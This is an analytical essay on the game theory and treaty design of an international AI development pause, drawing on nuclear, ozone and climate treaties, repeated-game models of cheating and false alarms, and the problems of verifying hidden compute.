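In the ten-state example, a self-enforcing pause would have five members. If nine states are pausing and one leaves, the other eight still gain by continuing, so their threat to stop isn't credible. The same is true with eight, seven or six members. With five members, each gets 1. If one leaves, the remaining four would get 4 − 4 = 0 by pausing, which is no better than stopping, so their threat to stop is credible and all five stay. The five outsiders get 5 each. The total gain is 30, half of the 60 that the ten states could have had.

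Making the pause more valuable doesn't help. Suppose each pausing state is worth 2 to every state instead of 1. A full pause would produce a total gain of 160, but three states are enough to make pausing worthwhile for those taking part, so the self-enforcing pause shrinks to three states and produces only 48. Members who gain more from their own restraint are less willing to abandon it to punish another state. Barrett found the same pattern more generally, and called it depressing that cooperation is often hardest when it would do the most good.

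States might still agree to bind themselves. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, modelled governments that choose a participation threshold before deciding whether to join a treaty. The governments choose a threshold that constrains them, but some countries remain outside. The model treats the threshold as binding, so it doesn't explain why members would respect it after a country refuses to join.

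Governments can also get everyone to sign by asking for very little. Barrett calls such treaties "broad but shallow" and thinks they are sometimes the best available. For a pause, this could mean a cap so far above current models that it wouldn't restrict anyone for years, so all ten states would join and keep building.

### When one outsider can undo everyone's restraint

Suppose instead that the pause is worth 10 to each state if all ten keep it, and nothing if any state continues development. Each state still gets 6 from a full pause. But if one refuses, the other nine would each lose 4 by pausing without it, so they will certainly abandon the pause. Their threat to do so, which failed before, is now believable, and the refusing state gets 0.

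Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, classified *public goods*, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they contributed, by how individual contributions determine the total amount. Economists had usually assumed that the amount was the sum of the contributions, as it is with cutting carbon emissions, where a tonne has the same effect whoever cuts it. The amount of a *weakest-link* good depends on the smallest contribution. A dyke around an island protects it only as well as the dyke's lowest stretch, so any one landowner who builds too low can leave the whole island exposed to flooding.

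Free riding should be rarer with weakest-link goods, because a landowner who builds a low stretch of a shared dike floods too. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported it. Governments in a pause would have a harder task, since they often can't see what the others have contributed.

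The weakest-link pause is an assurance game with ten players. No state wants to be the only one that continues, but a state that pauses while another continues loses 4. Pausing is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others will pause is above 40%. If their decisions are independent, each must be about 90% likely to pause. An entry threshold helps because a state that signs doesn't have to pause until the others have signed too, but it doesn't address the fear that one of them will sign and then cheat.

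Most real problems fall between the two kinds. In the ten-state example, the remaining nine will abandon the pause if one refusal reduces its value to each of them below 4, which is what each gives up by pausing. So one outsider can end the pause only if its refusal destroys most of the benefits.

### Which kind of problem AI is

AI is a weakest-link problem if a superintelligence that escapes human control would kill people everywhere, no matter who built it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, wrote that a single incautious project outside the agreement could nullify every member's sacrifice.

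In a footnote to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), Barrett allowed for a similar case, in which crossing a known threshold would be catastrophic for every country. States would then stay below it out of self-interest, much as they would cooperate to stop an asteroid that was certain to hit the Earth. He didn't think climate change had such a threshold.

A danger threshold gives governments a reason to hold back on AI only if they believe it exists and know roughly where it is. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so a government could convince itself that its next model would fall below the threshold. A government that expects to keep control of whatever it builds won't believe there is a threshold at all.

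The value of a partial pause also depends on the kind of danger. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If all of them continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If nine stop, it falls to 1%. This is close to a total-effort problem, and the nine have good reason to stop even if the tenth refuses. But if catastrophe is certain once anyone reaches a particular level of capability, and the tenth continues, the nine would change only who reaches that level and when by stopping.

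Delay alone could still be valuable. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, compared with the six months they expect from an American pause alone. If researchers could use two years to make AI much safer, the two countries should pause even if no other country joined. An all-or-nothing rule with a long list of required states would prevent that pause and lose those two years.

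This suggests that AI is, for now, a weakest-link problem only among the few countries at or near the frontier, where one refusal could ruin a pause within months. The MIRI team's account of the supply chain supports a short list of countries that a pause needs. Besides Taiwan's factories and the Netherlands' machines, the industry depends on American companies, mostly Nvidia, to design the great majority of AI chips. It also depends on two Korean companies and one American company that dominate the market for specialised memory.

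The short list of states that must join could grow, because outsiders can keep improving their algorithms during a pause. A treaty might require two states to join in its first year and several more by its tenth.

If only two states have to join, the threat to abandon the pause becomes easy to believe, since neither government would pause alone. But neither would pause alone even without an all-or-nothing clause. The clause would mainly set a date for both to begin, without giving either a new reason to join.

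### The price of unanimity

Even when every government wants a treaty, a parliament may reject it, or an election may bring in a government that dislikes it. Suppose each required state has a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others.

| Threshold | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| Both of two states | 90% |
| All of ten states | 60% |
| At least eight of ten | 99% |
| All of forty-four states | 10% |
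| At least forty of forty-four | 93% |

Allowing up to four of the forty-four states to stay out raises the chance of success from 10% to 93%. For a 90% chance that all forty-four ratify, each would have to be about 99.8% likely to do so. These figures give every state equal weight, but a treaty could meet the threshold of forty without the four states that matter most. They also assume that states decide independently. In practice, one large country's ratification may bring in several others, and a quarrel between two rivals may keep both out.

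Some states would also refuse on purpose. A *hold-out* is a state that delays or refuses to join, sometimes to get better terms. In the original ten-state example, if the other nine are ready to pause without the tenth, its membership is worth only 1 to each of them, so it can demand at most 9 in total. If the treaty would collapse without it, each of the nine stands to lose 6, so it can demand up to 54. The rule that stops it from free riding therefore lets it demand much more. Its threat to stay out is partly a bluff, since it would lose 6 as well, but a government that cares less about the danger than the others can bluff convincingly.

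### Forty-four states and the nuclear test ban

The clearest real example of an all-or-nothing rule is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996 and binds nobody until 44 named states have ratified it. *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg* (Koplow, 2017), a law article that proposes a way around this rule, explains how negotiators chose those states.

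Many negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty wanted a government to give up testing only when its potential enemies did the same. They agreed that certain states had to join from the start, but not on which ones. India didn't want the treaty to name it as a required state because that might imply it was a problem. Others objected to giving nuclear powers a special status. The negotiators considered lists of between 29 and 93 countries, and chose the states that were taking part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. This criterion looked neutral, but it gave a veto to countries such as Peru and Bangladesh. A pause that required every country with a large data centre to join would have a similar problem.

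The Chemical Weapons Convention also influenced the choice. It needed ratification by any 65 states, and the test-ban negotiators wanted to avoid what they could see might happen under that rule: the convention taking effect without the United States or Russia, which had by far the largest chemical arsenals. The United States ratified it four days before it took effect in April 1997, and Russia followed in November. The prospect of the convention starting without them seems to have hurried them along, which is the opposite of what supporters of an all-or-nothing rule would expect.

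The test ban has still not taken effect after thirty years. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force, while India, North Korea and Pakistan haven't signed. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, after opponents argued that it would hold back the American arsenal and that rivals could cheat undetected. No required state has ratified since Indonesia in February 2012, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

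Koplow names China, Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt among the states that insisted on the long list. Of those five, only Britain is still a ratifying state. Some of the others may have changed their minds later, but a government that doesn't want a treaty to bind it has a reason to support a condition that others are unlikely to meet. So a government's support for an all-or-nothing pause would be poor evidence that it wanted to pause.

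The rule is also hard to change, because the treaty's amendment procedure doesn't work until the treaty is in force. Koplow therefore suggests a second treaty through which willing states would apply the ban among themselves. In the 1990s, the negotiators had considered a similar waiver that would have let any state bind itself early. A 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America had such a waiver, which allowed the treaty to bind most of the region decades before Cuba, the last country to join, ratified it in 2002.

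The treaty's failure to take effect has done less harm than one might expect. Russia last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in July 1996, and only North Korea has tested this century, most recently in 2017. A global monitoring network is operating, although on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty takes effect. Governments evidently can restrain themselves without an all-or-nothing treaty. But the United States had already carried out more than a thousand tests and probably had little left to learn from another, whereas a country pausing AI would be giving up its next and most valuable step.

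Informal restraint is also easy to question. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025, and that Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which they denied. Trump said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis" because of what other countries were doing. His energy secretary quickly denied that any nuclear explosions were planned, and none had taken place by September 2026. A treaty in force would at least have allowed inspectors to investigate the accusation.

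### Partial thresholds in Montreal and Kyoto

Environmental negotiators have usually chosen thresholds that let a treaty start without everyone.

| Treaty | Threshold | In force | Could one state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban (1996) | All 44 named states | No | Yes, any of the 44 |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Any 65 states | 1997 | No |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 | 1989 | Only with over a third of consumption |
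| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 2005 | Only with over 45% of those emissions |

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect on January 1, 1989, less than sixteen months after governments agreed on it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

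Barrett gives much of the credit to the treaty's trade rules. Members could not trade in the restricted chemicals, or in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The threat was believable because carrying it out would help members by keeping production from moving to those countries, which would have cost members business and undone their cuts. Once enough countries had joined, each remaining country did better by joining than by losing access to their markets. The threshold of two-thirds of consumption ensured that those markets would be large from the first day. Barrett wrote in 2008 that the threat had worked without members ever needing to carry it out.

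These trade rules also treat countries unequally. Barrett thinks they pretty obviously violate trade law's principle of non-discrimination, although no government had complained. One of the most successful environmental treaties reached universal membership by discriminating against outsiders and by offering poorer countries easier terms and money. Richer members had paid $2.27 billion into its fund by July 2007.

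The ozone problem was also unusually easy to solve in other ways. Phasing out the chemicals was fairly cheap compared with the skin cancers it prevented, and the companies that made them were in a good position to sell the replacements. AI developers have no obvious replacement to sell for the models a pause would forbid.

Kyoto's double threshold could still be met without the United States, which produced about 36% of the relevant emissions. When it announced in 2001 that it wouldn't ratify, the other industrialised countries still had about 64%, but this left little room for anyone else to refuse. Japan and Canada had nearly 12% between them, enough to keep the treaty from taking effect if both refused, and they insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. Barrett attributes their demand to fear of losing industry to the United States, but the threshold made it harder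 to turn down. Russia, with about 17%, could now block the treaty alone. It ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect the following February. The treaty already gave Russia a large surplus of emission permits, so it could join without cutting emissions.

Barrett concluded that making Kyoto's limits conditional on wide membership had "done little to change behaviour". The European Union's conditional offers also had little effect. In 1992 it proposed a carbon tax if other rich countries adopted one, and dropped the idea when they refused. At Kyoto it offered a 15% cut on similar terms and ended up with 8%. Europe's restraint wasn't worth enough to other governments for them to change their own policies.

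### Countries outside an AI pause

Most AI proposals resemble the Montreal Protocol more than the nuclear test ban. The MIRI team argue that partial membership is "not a deal-breaker", even though they think one project outside the agreement could doom everyone. They propose preventing any outsider from completing one.

Members would deny outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment, and stop them from renting computing power in member countries. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's existing stock would become less useful over time. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, because a few experienced researchers who moved abroad could greatly help an outside project. Poorer countries that joined would get technical and financial help.

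If a state outside the treaty still moved towards superintelligence, members would start with sanctions, then interfere with its computers, and finally seize or disable its hardware. A state that left the treaty would have twelve months to help neutralise its most dangerous equipment, and would face the same measures if it then pursued superintelligence. That should make leaving less attractive, but it could also discourage a government from joining if it wants to be sure it can leave.

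Some of these measures pass Barrett's test of credibility more easily than others. Withholding chips passes, although the members' chipmakers would lose sales. Members might also be glad to ban AI services from countries with looser rules, because the ban would protect their own companies. Sabotage or an attack would harm the members much more, especially against a nuclear power, so the threat is less credible where it would be needed most. The MIRI team cite the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how governments can treat a country that defies them, but North Korea has nuclear weapons despite those severe sanctions.

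Outsiders also create problems for members before building anything dangerous. Members have to monitor them, which is expensive for small countries in the early years, when few members share the work. A member could also secretly move its research to an outsider's territory, so each additional outsider gives rivals one more place to suspect hidden work.

All of this assumes that the United States and China both join. Together with their allies, they could keep almost any other country from making advanced chips, so the coalition can use pressure where smaller countries don't agree. But pressure can't replace the consent of either the United States or China. Without China, the coalition would face a country that already has large computing centres and is trying to build every part of the chip supply chain itself. Without the United States, it would lack most of the world's chip designers.

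## What happens when one breach releases everyone

In the harshest version of a pause that starts for everyone at once, any apparent breach releases every party, and all of them go back to building. That gives each party a strong reason not to cheat, but it also lets one mistake end the agreement.

### How much the threat of collapse deters

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI pause between two rival countries. In each period, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it secretly breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. If the countries chose only once, each would cheat, as in any prisoners' dilemma.

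If the pause continues from period to period, a cheater also has to consider what it loses later. Let *δ*, the *discount factor*, be the value a government puts today on a payoff of 1 in the next period. If it complies forever, it gets 2.5/(1 − *δ*). If it cheats, the others find out after one period and race from then on, so it gets 3.2 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*), compliance is at least as good when

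2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − *δ*) + 1.0*δ*, or *δ* ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32.

So even a very impatient government would comply. If the others take four periods to find out, the cheater gets 3.2 in each of them, and the condition becomes *δ*⁴ ≥ 0.32, or *δ* ≥ 0.75.

These conditions are still easy to meet. A government that discounts the future by 10% a year would comply even if the others took ten years to notice a breach. But this calculation assumes that the race, once it resumes, is as even as it would have been without the cheating. A country that had secretly trained better models for ten years would presumably have won already. An AI pause therefore depends on the others discovering a breach in time to respond.

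### What false alarms cost

Inspectors will sometimes suspect a country that has done nothing wrong. Suppose nobody cheats, but each party has a 1% chance per quarter of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others, and any alarm ends the pause. With two parties, the chance of an alarm in a quarter is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so the pause lasts about 12.6 years on average. With ten parties, the chance is 9.6% and the average is 2.6 years. The chance that the pause lasts five years falls from 67% with two parties to 13% with ten.

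The alternative is to end the pause for a while and then resume it. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members face uncertain demand. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold more than its share, or only that customers bought less. In their model, a fall in demand can set off a price war even though nobody has cheated, because members would be tempted to cheat if low prices never brought a response.

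The table applies this idea to a pause, using the same payoffs and false-alarm rate and a discount factor of 0.98 per quarter. The value of the pause is each country's gain over a permanent race, as a share of the gain it would get without false alarms. The last column shows the lowest probability of an alarm, in a quarter when somebody cheats, at which cheating brings no net gain.

| Parties | What follows an alarm | Value of the pause | Chance of an alarm needed to deter |
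|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Permanent race | 51% | 4% |
| 2 | One-year race, then a new pause | 93% | 15% |
| 10 | Permanent race | 18% | 15% |
| 10 | One-year race, then a new pause | 73% | 26% |

If an apparent breach ends the pause permanently, the pause can deter cheating even with very poor detection, but false alarms then destroy half its value with two parties and most of it with ten. With better detection, a much milder response deters cheating just as well.

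A one-year race is harder to reverse than a price war, though. Cartel members can go back to their old prices, but countries would keep the models they had built and what they had learned. Each false alarm would therefore mean that the next pause starts with more capable and perhaps more dangerous AI. Responding to a breach without building more AI would avoid this problem.

### Retaliation in proportion

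If a government loses a WTO case and doesn't change its policy, the winner can ask to withdraw trade concessions, but only up to the value of the harm it is suffering. In a dispute over European banana imports, the United States wanted to retaliate against $520 million of trade a year. In 1999 arbitrators put the harm at $191.4 million and allowed no more than that. The dispute didn't release any other WTO member from its commitments, and the two sides remained bound by the rest of theirs.

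Gan's payoffs allow a rough comparison between this rule and collapse. In the model, a country that keeps pausing while its rival advances gets 0.6, which is 1.9 less than in a mutual pause, and the cheater gains 0.7. A penalty equal to the harm would deter a single breach if the chance of catching it was at least 0.7/1.9, or 37%. If getting caught led to a race instead, the cheater's payoff would fall from 3.2 to 1.0, and the chance of detection would have to be at least 32%. On these numbers, the threat of collapse deters cheating only slightly better than a proportionate penalty.

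The difficulty is finding a penalty that lowers the cheater's payoff by 1.9 without restarting the race. Withholding chips from the cheater or making it give up some of its computing power might work. The most literal version of equivalence would allow B one training run as large as A's illegal one, which would restore the balance but add a second dangerous model.

Equivalent retaliation also suits tariffs better than training runs because exporters notice a tariff quickly. The WTO normally authorises retaliation only for harm that continues after the ruling, so a government can break a rule for a few years and face no retaliation for that period. A country that needed only one secret training run would have finished it before the ruling.

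Laboratory experiments also favour restraint in retaliating when mistakes are common. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which chance sometimes changed a player's choice. Where cooperation could be sustained, the successful strategies didn't retaliate for a first defection. FORRT's replication database lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded. In a related experiment, Rand and Fudenberg let players see what their partners had meant to do, and cooperation rose to about the level of games without mistakes. Governments can't see each other's intentions so directly, but the result suggests it is worth finding out whether a breach was deliberate before responding.

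Unreliable punishment can itself weaken cooperation. In the group experiment described in *The cost of noise* (2021), players could pay to punish those who contributed too little to a common fund. When chance made the effect of punishment very uncertain, the share who punished somebody rose from 35% to 53% and players spent more on punishment, but contributions still fell. Many players hedged by giving about half of the maximum. The equivalent for a pause might be a government that mostly complies but keeps a secret programme in reserve.

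### Why collective punishment works worse in larger groups

David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that his failure would mean "the abandoning of the whole project", but that a thousand people could never manage it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) quote this passage in *Repeated Games with Many Players* and then ask what large groups need in order to cooperate.

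Suppose the members of a group learn only whether anybody defected each period. Without mistakes, this can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because each member knows that its own defection would make cooperation collapse. But suppose each of 100 members has a 1% chance of appearing to defect by accident. The group then sees a defection in 63% of periods when everyone means to cooperate. A member who cheats makes little difference to what the others see, so the threat of collapse hardly deters it. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that as a group grows, punishing everyone together can sustain cooperation only if members are extraordinarily patient.

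Real large groups punish the individual violator instead of releasing everyone. For example, a Canadian federation of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers monitors each member's sales. It can search a violator's premises, impound the syrup, impose fines and eventually seize the farm. No producer follows the rules out of fear that the whole federation will collapse.

In an earlier paper, *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022), the same two economists assumed that a few members of a large group will never cooperate. The others then keep cooperating only if the group can make defectors worse off than everyone else. Fines for not contributing can be enough to sustain cooperation, but rewards for contributing aren't. A collapse doesn't meet this condition, because it hurts the members who complied as much as the one that didn't.

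These theorems concern very large groups, but a pause might have only two required parties, or ten. With two, ending the pause is a targeted punishment, because it hurts only the violator and the country that chooses to end it. The theorems are a stronger argument against releasing everyone after one breach when the treaty is worldwide.

### A pause with a shrinking response window

In Gan's model, the punishment is also a return to the race, but a country can impose it only if it discovers the cheating in time. The *response window* is the time a complying country has to respond to a secret advance before it becomes decisive.

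The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so the follower slows down and takes 12 months to catch up. These 12 months are the leader's response window at the start of a pause.

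Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and it expects half of that control if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breach is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaches, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 to each. A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Since 1.0 is better than 0.6, a country that catches its rival cheating will restart development, so its threat to do so is believable.

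Cooperation then has to meet two conditions.

1. **Cheating must not pay.** If monitoring would reveal a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of a finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With the payoffs above, that chance must be at least 32%, the same fraction as in the repeated game. This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383.
2. **Monitoring must be worth its cost.** Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring and gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing. It will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month.

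The two conditions are compatible only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The window starts at 12 months, when cheap monitoring is enough. But in the model, each country's stock of chips doubles every six months during the pause. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and takes less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

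| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The pause holds until month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race for 1.0 than be left with 0.70.

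Several changes move that date:

| Change to the model | Last month at which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
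| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

In the model, the latest a breach can occur in a planned 36-month pause is month 31.8, because a later breach couldn't succeed before the pause ended. Equal safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, which makes a breach less tempting.

Similar rivals have less time because a strong follower doesn't depend on the leader. A follower with the leader's computing power would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. It could still enter a pause if monitoring cost half as much. Between countries with equal capabilities, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so the time available depends on how large a decisive lead is. If a six-month lead is decisive, no pause can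 start at the model's baseline monitoring cost.

### How far to trust the 18.9 months

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and the results depend heavily on several of them. In the model, the follower counts as winning once it passes the point where the leader paused. But in the same simulation, the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI better than the top human experts in every field. A breach is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military use.

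The leader's temptation to cheat gets less attention. The model assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If growing computing power shortens that window too, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the pause lasts only until month 12.4.

The chances of catastrophe are also much lower in the game than in the scenario behind it, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating early on would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. The pause can hold only from then until month 10.4.

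Finally, the model assumes that every finding of a breach is correct. At the false-alarm rate used earlier, a two-country pause of 36 months would have about a one-in-five chance of ending by mistake. If that happened halfway through on average, the gain from pausing would fall from 1.5 to about 1.34. With everything else unchanged, the countries would need a window of 10 months instead of 6.89, and the pause would stop holding around month 7. This probably overstates the effect, because a false alarm would sometimes interrupt a real breach. A modest error rate could still matter more than most of the changes in the table.

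The direction of the result still holds, because in every variant where the window was open at the start, it was shorter after two years. A pause would need monitoring that improves over time or a limit on the number of new chips, as well as a good inspection system on the first day.

### Why a pact that is easy to leave may last longer

Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that making a pause hard to leave could make it less stable. They compare two agreements that rely on security devices built into AI chips. In one, the devices only report what the chips are doing, so a country can break the rules at any time but others will see it. In the other, the devices block forbidden work, and no country can change the rules alone.

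Suppose A secretly finds a way around the devices. Under the reporting agreement, B can restart as soon as it learns of the breach. Under the stricter agreement, B's chips stay locked against forbidden work, and B has to find its own way around the locks while A builds a lead. The locks therefore make cheating harder but more rewarding.

Aarne and Petrie model how large the reward for winning can be before a pact fails. They give a mutual pause a value of 1 and both catastrophe and defeat a value of 0. If winning is worth *U*, the chance of catastrophe in a race is *D*, and the first country to break the pact wins with probability *P*, cheating has a lower expected value than pausing as long as *U*(1 − *D*)*P* is below 1. When *D* is 10%, *P* must be below 74% if *U* is 1.5 and below 56% if *U* is 2. Quick detection and an easy exit keep *P* near one half, because the other side loses little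 time.

In their model, defeat by a rival is as bad as human extinction, which exaggerates how bad a race would be for any government that would prefer defeat to extinction. They also warn that both countries keep large numbers of unrestricted chips under the reporting agreement, so if the pact fails, the race resumes immediately at full speed.

The model also assumes that any detected breach ends the agreement, but the argument holds without this assumption. B's ability to respond quickly deters A, and B can have that ability without a rule that forces it to respond or releases eight other countries at the same time.

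### What inspectors could find

In all these models, the outcome depends on how likely inspectors are to find a secret programme, and how soon. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide detection into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

Satellites can find large data centres. One image classifier identified every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, but it missed all four smaller ones. Large sites need distinctive cooling towers, while a site with 1,000 of these chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel or a hospital. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. If a government is hiding a site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million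 of the world's about 20 million advanced AI chips can't be traced to an owner.

Small sites matter because the proposed limits are low. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about a month, and 100 would take less than ten months. Developers can also spread one training run over many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as a growing problem for inspections.

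Limits on research are even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power to produce about half of the new methods in two leading models, and that no known technique could reliably find such small clusters. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, and several depend more on people than on machines, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and inspectors stationed permanently at AI companies. There are probably tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough to make these checks practical.

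Known data centres are easier to monitor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a site. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches those fingerprints, without handing over the data in advance. This method can't detect undeclared sites.

Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) needed years of research, though they thought physical inspections could often substitute for them. Small trials had begun by the second half of 2026, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two. Amodo, an engineering company, is testing a system that checks declared computations by repeating them on a rack of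 Nvidia chips, which is far smaller than a national network of data centres. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team attacking its verification tools and publishing the results, including failures.

Searching for smaller sites would also produce more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 0.1 megawatts, about enough for 100 H100s. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 innocent sites and one secret one with a test that always detects the secret site but wrongly flags 1% of the others. They would get about 101 alarms, about 100 of them false. The test would be very useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but if any alarm ended the pause, a false one would almost certainly end it.

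### Whether a common switch reduces suspicion

A common switch doesn't show either government what the other is building. It can reduce suspicion only by giving a rival a reason not to cheat. Between two countries it adds little deterrence, because each would stop complying anyway if it caught the other cheating. It deters more in a larger pause, where a cheater would face a race against everyone, but that is also where false alarms are most frequent and collective punishment works worst. Overall, a common switch seems to do much more to raise the stakes of suspicion than to reduce it.

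Releasing everyone after one breach could make cheating harder to prove. An inspector who knows that reporting a breach will restart a worldwide race has a strong reason to call the evidence inconclusive, and governments that want the pause to survive will encourage that. A government that wants the pause to end could openly break a minor rule, or exaggerate another government's breach, to escape its obligations without formally leaving. If each breach instead led to a separate response, inspectors could report small violations without putting the whole agreement at risk.

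A better sequence would start with a demand for an explanation and a short-notice inspection. If the inspectors confirmed a breach, the other countries would penalize the one responsible, and they would resume development only if the breach threatened to become decisive. The main drawback is delay. In Gan's model, each month between a finding and a restart makes the pause fail about four months sooner. Governments could avoid some of the delay by preparing to restart while inspectors are still checking, although a rival might mistake the preparations for a breach.

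## Equal rules between unequal powers

A uniform pause may disadvantage a country even if everyone complies, because it preserves the leader's lead. If military power comes to depend on having the best AI, a government in second place may see the pause as a commitment to stay behind.

The leader could answer that a pause also spares the follower a dangerous race. In Gan's model, where control over the future counts four times as much as survival, a race is worth 1.0 to a follower that expects to win half of that control. If a freeze left the follower with a share *s* of control, a pause that everyone kept would be worth 0.9(1 + 4*s*) − 0.2 to it, which is more than 1.0 when *s* is above about 8%. So the follower might sign a very unequal deal to avoid the race.

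The follower would be much less likely to keep that deal. With a small share, it gains little from the pause and could gain a lot by secretly getting ahead. With Gan's monitoring costs, the follower wouldn't pay for enough inspection to deter its own cheating, even on the first day, unless its share, *s*, was at least 43%. A frozen lead therefore endangers compliance even when the follower's share is well above what it needs to join.

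Gan also tests unequal shares, but assumes that a pause preserves whatever share each country would have had in a race. The pause can hold until month 18.9 if the follower expects a 50% share, until month 10.8 if it expects 45%, and until month 2.9 if it expects 40%.

### How far behind China is

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In April 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

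In July, the gap between American and Chinese AI briefly seemed to have closed. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gave a possible gap of up to nine months.

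Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap by performance. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Both descriptions could be right, since a 3% gap equals a six-month lag if the best score on a test rises by half a percent a month.

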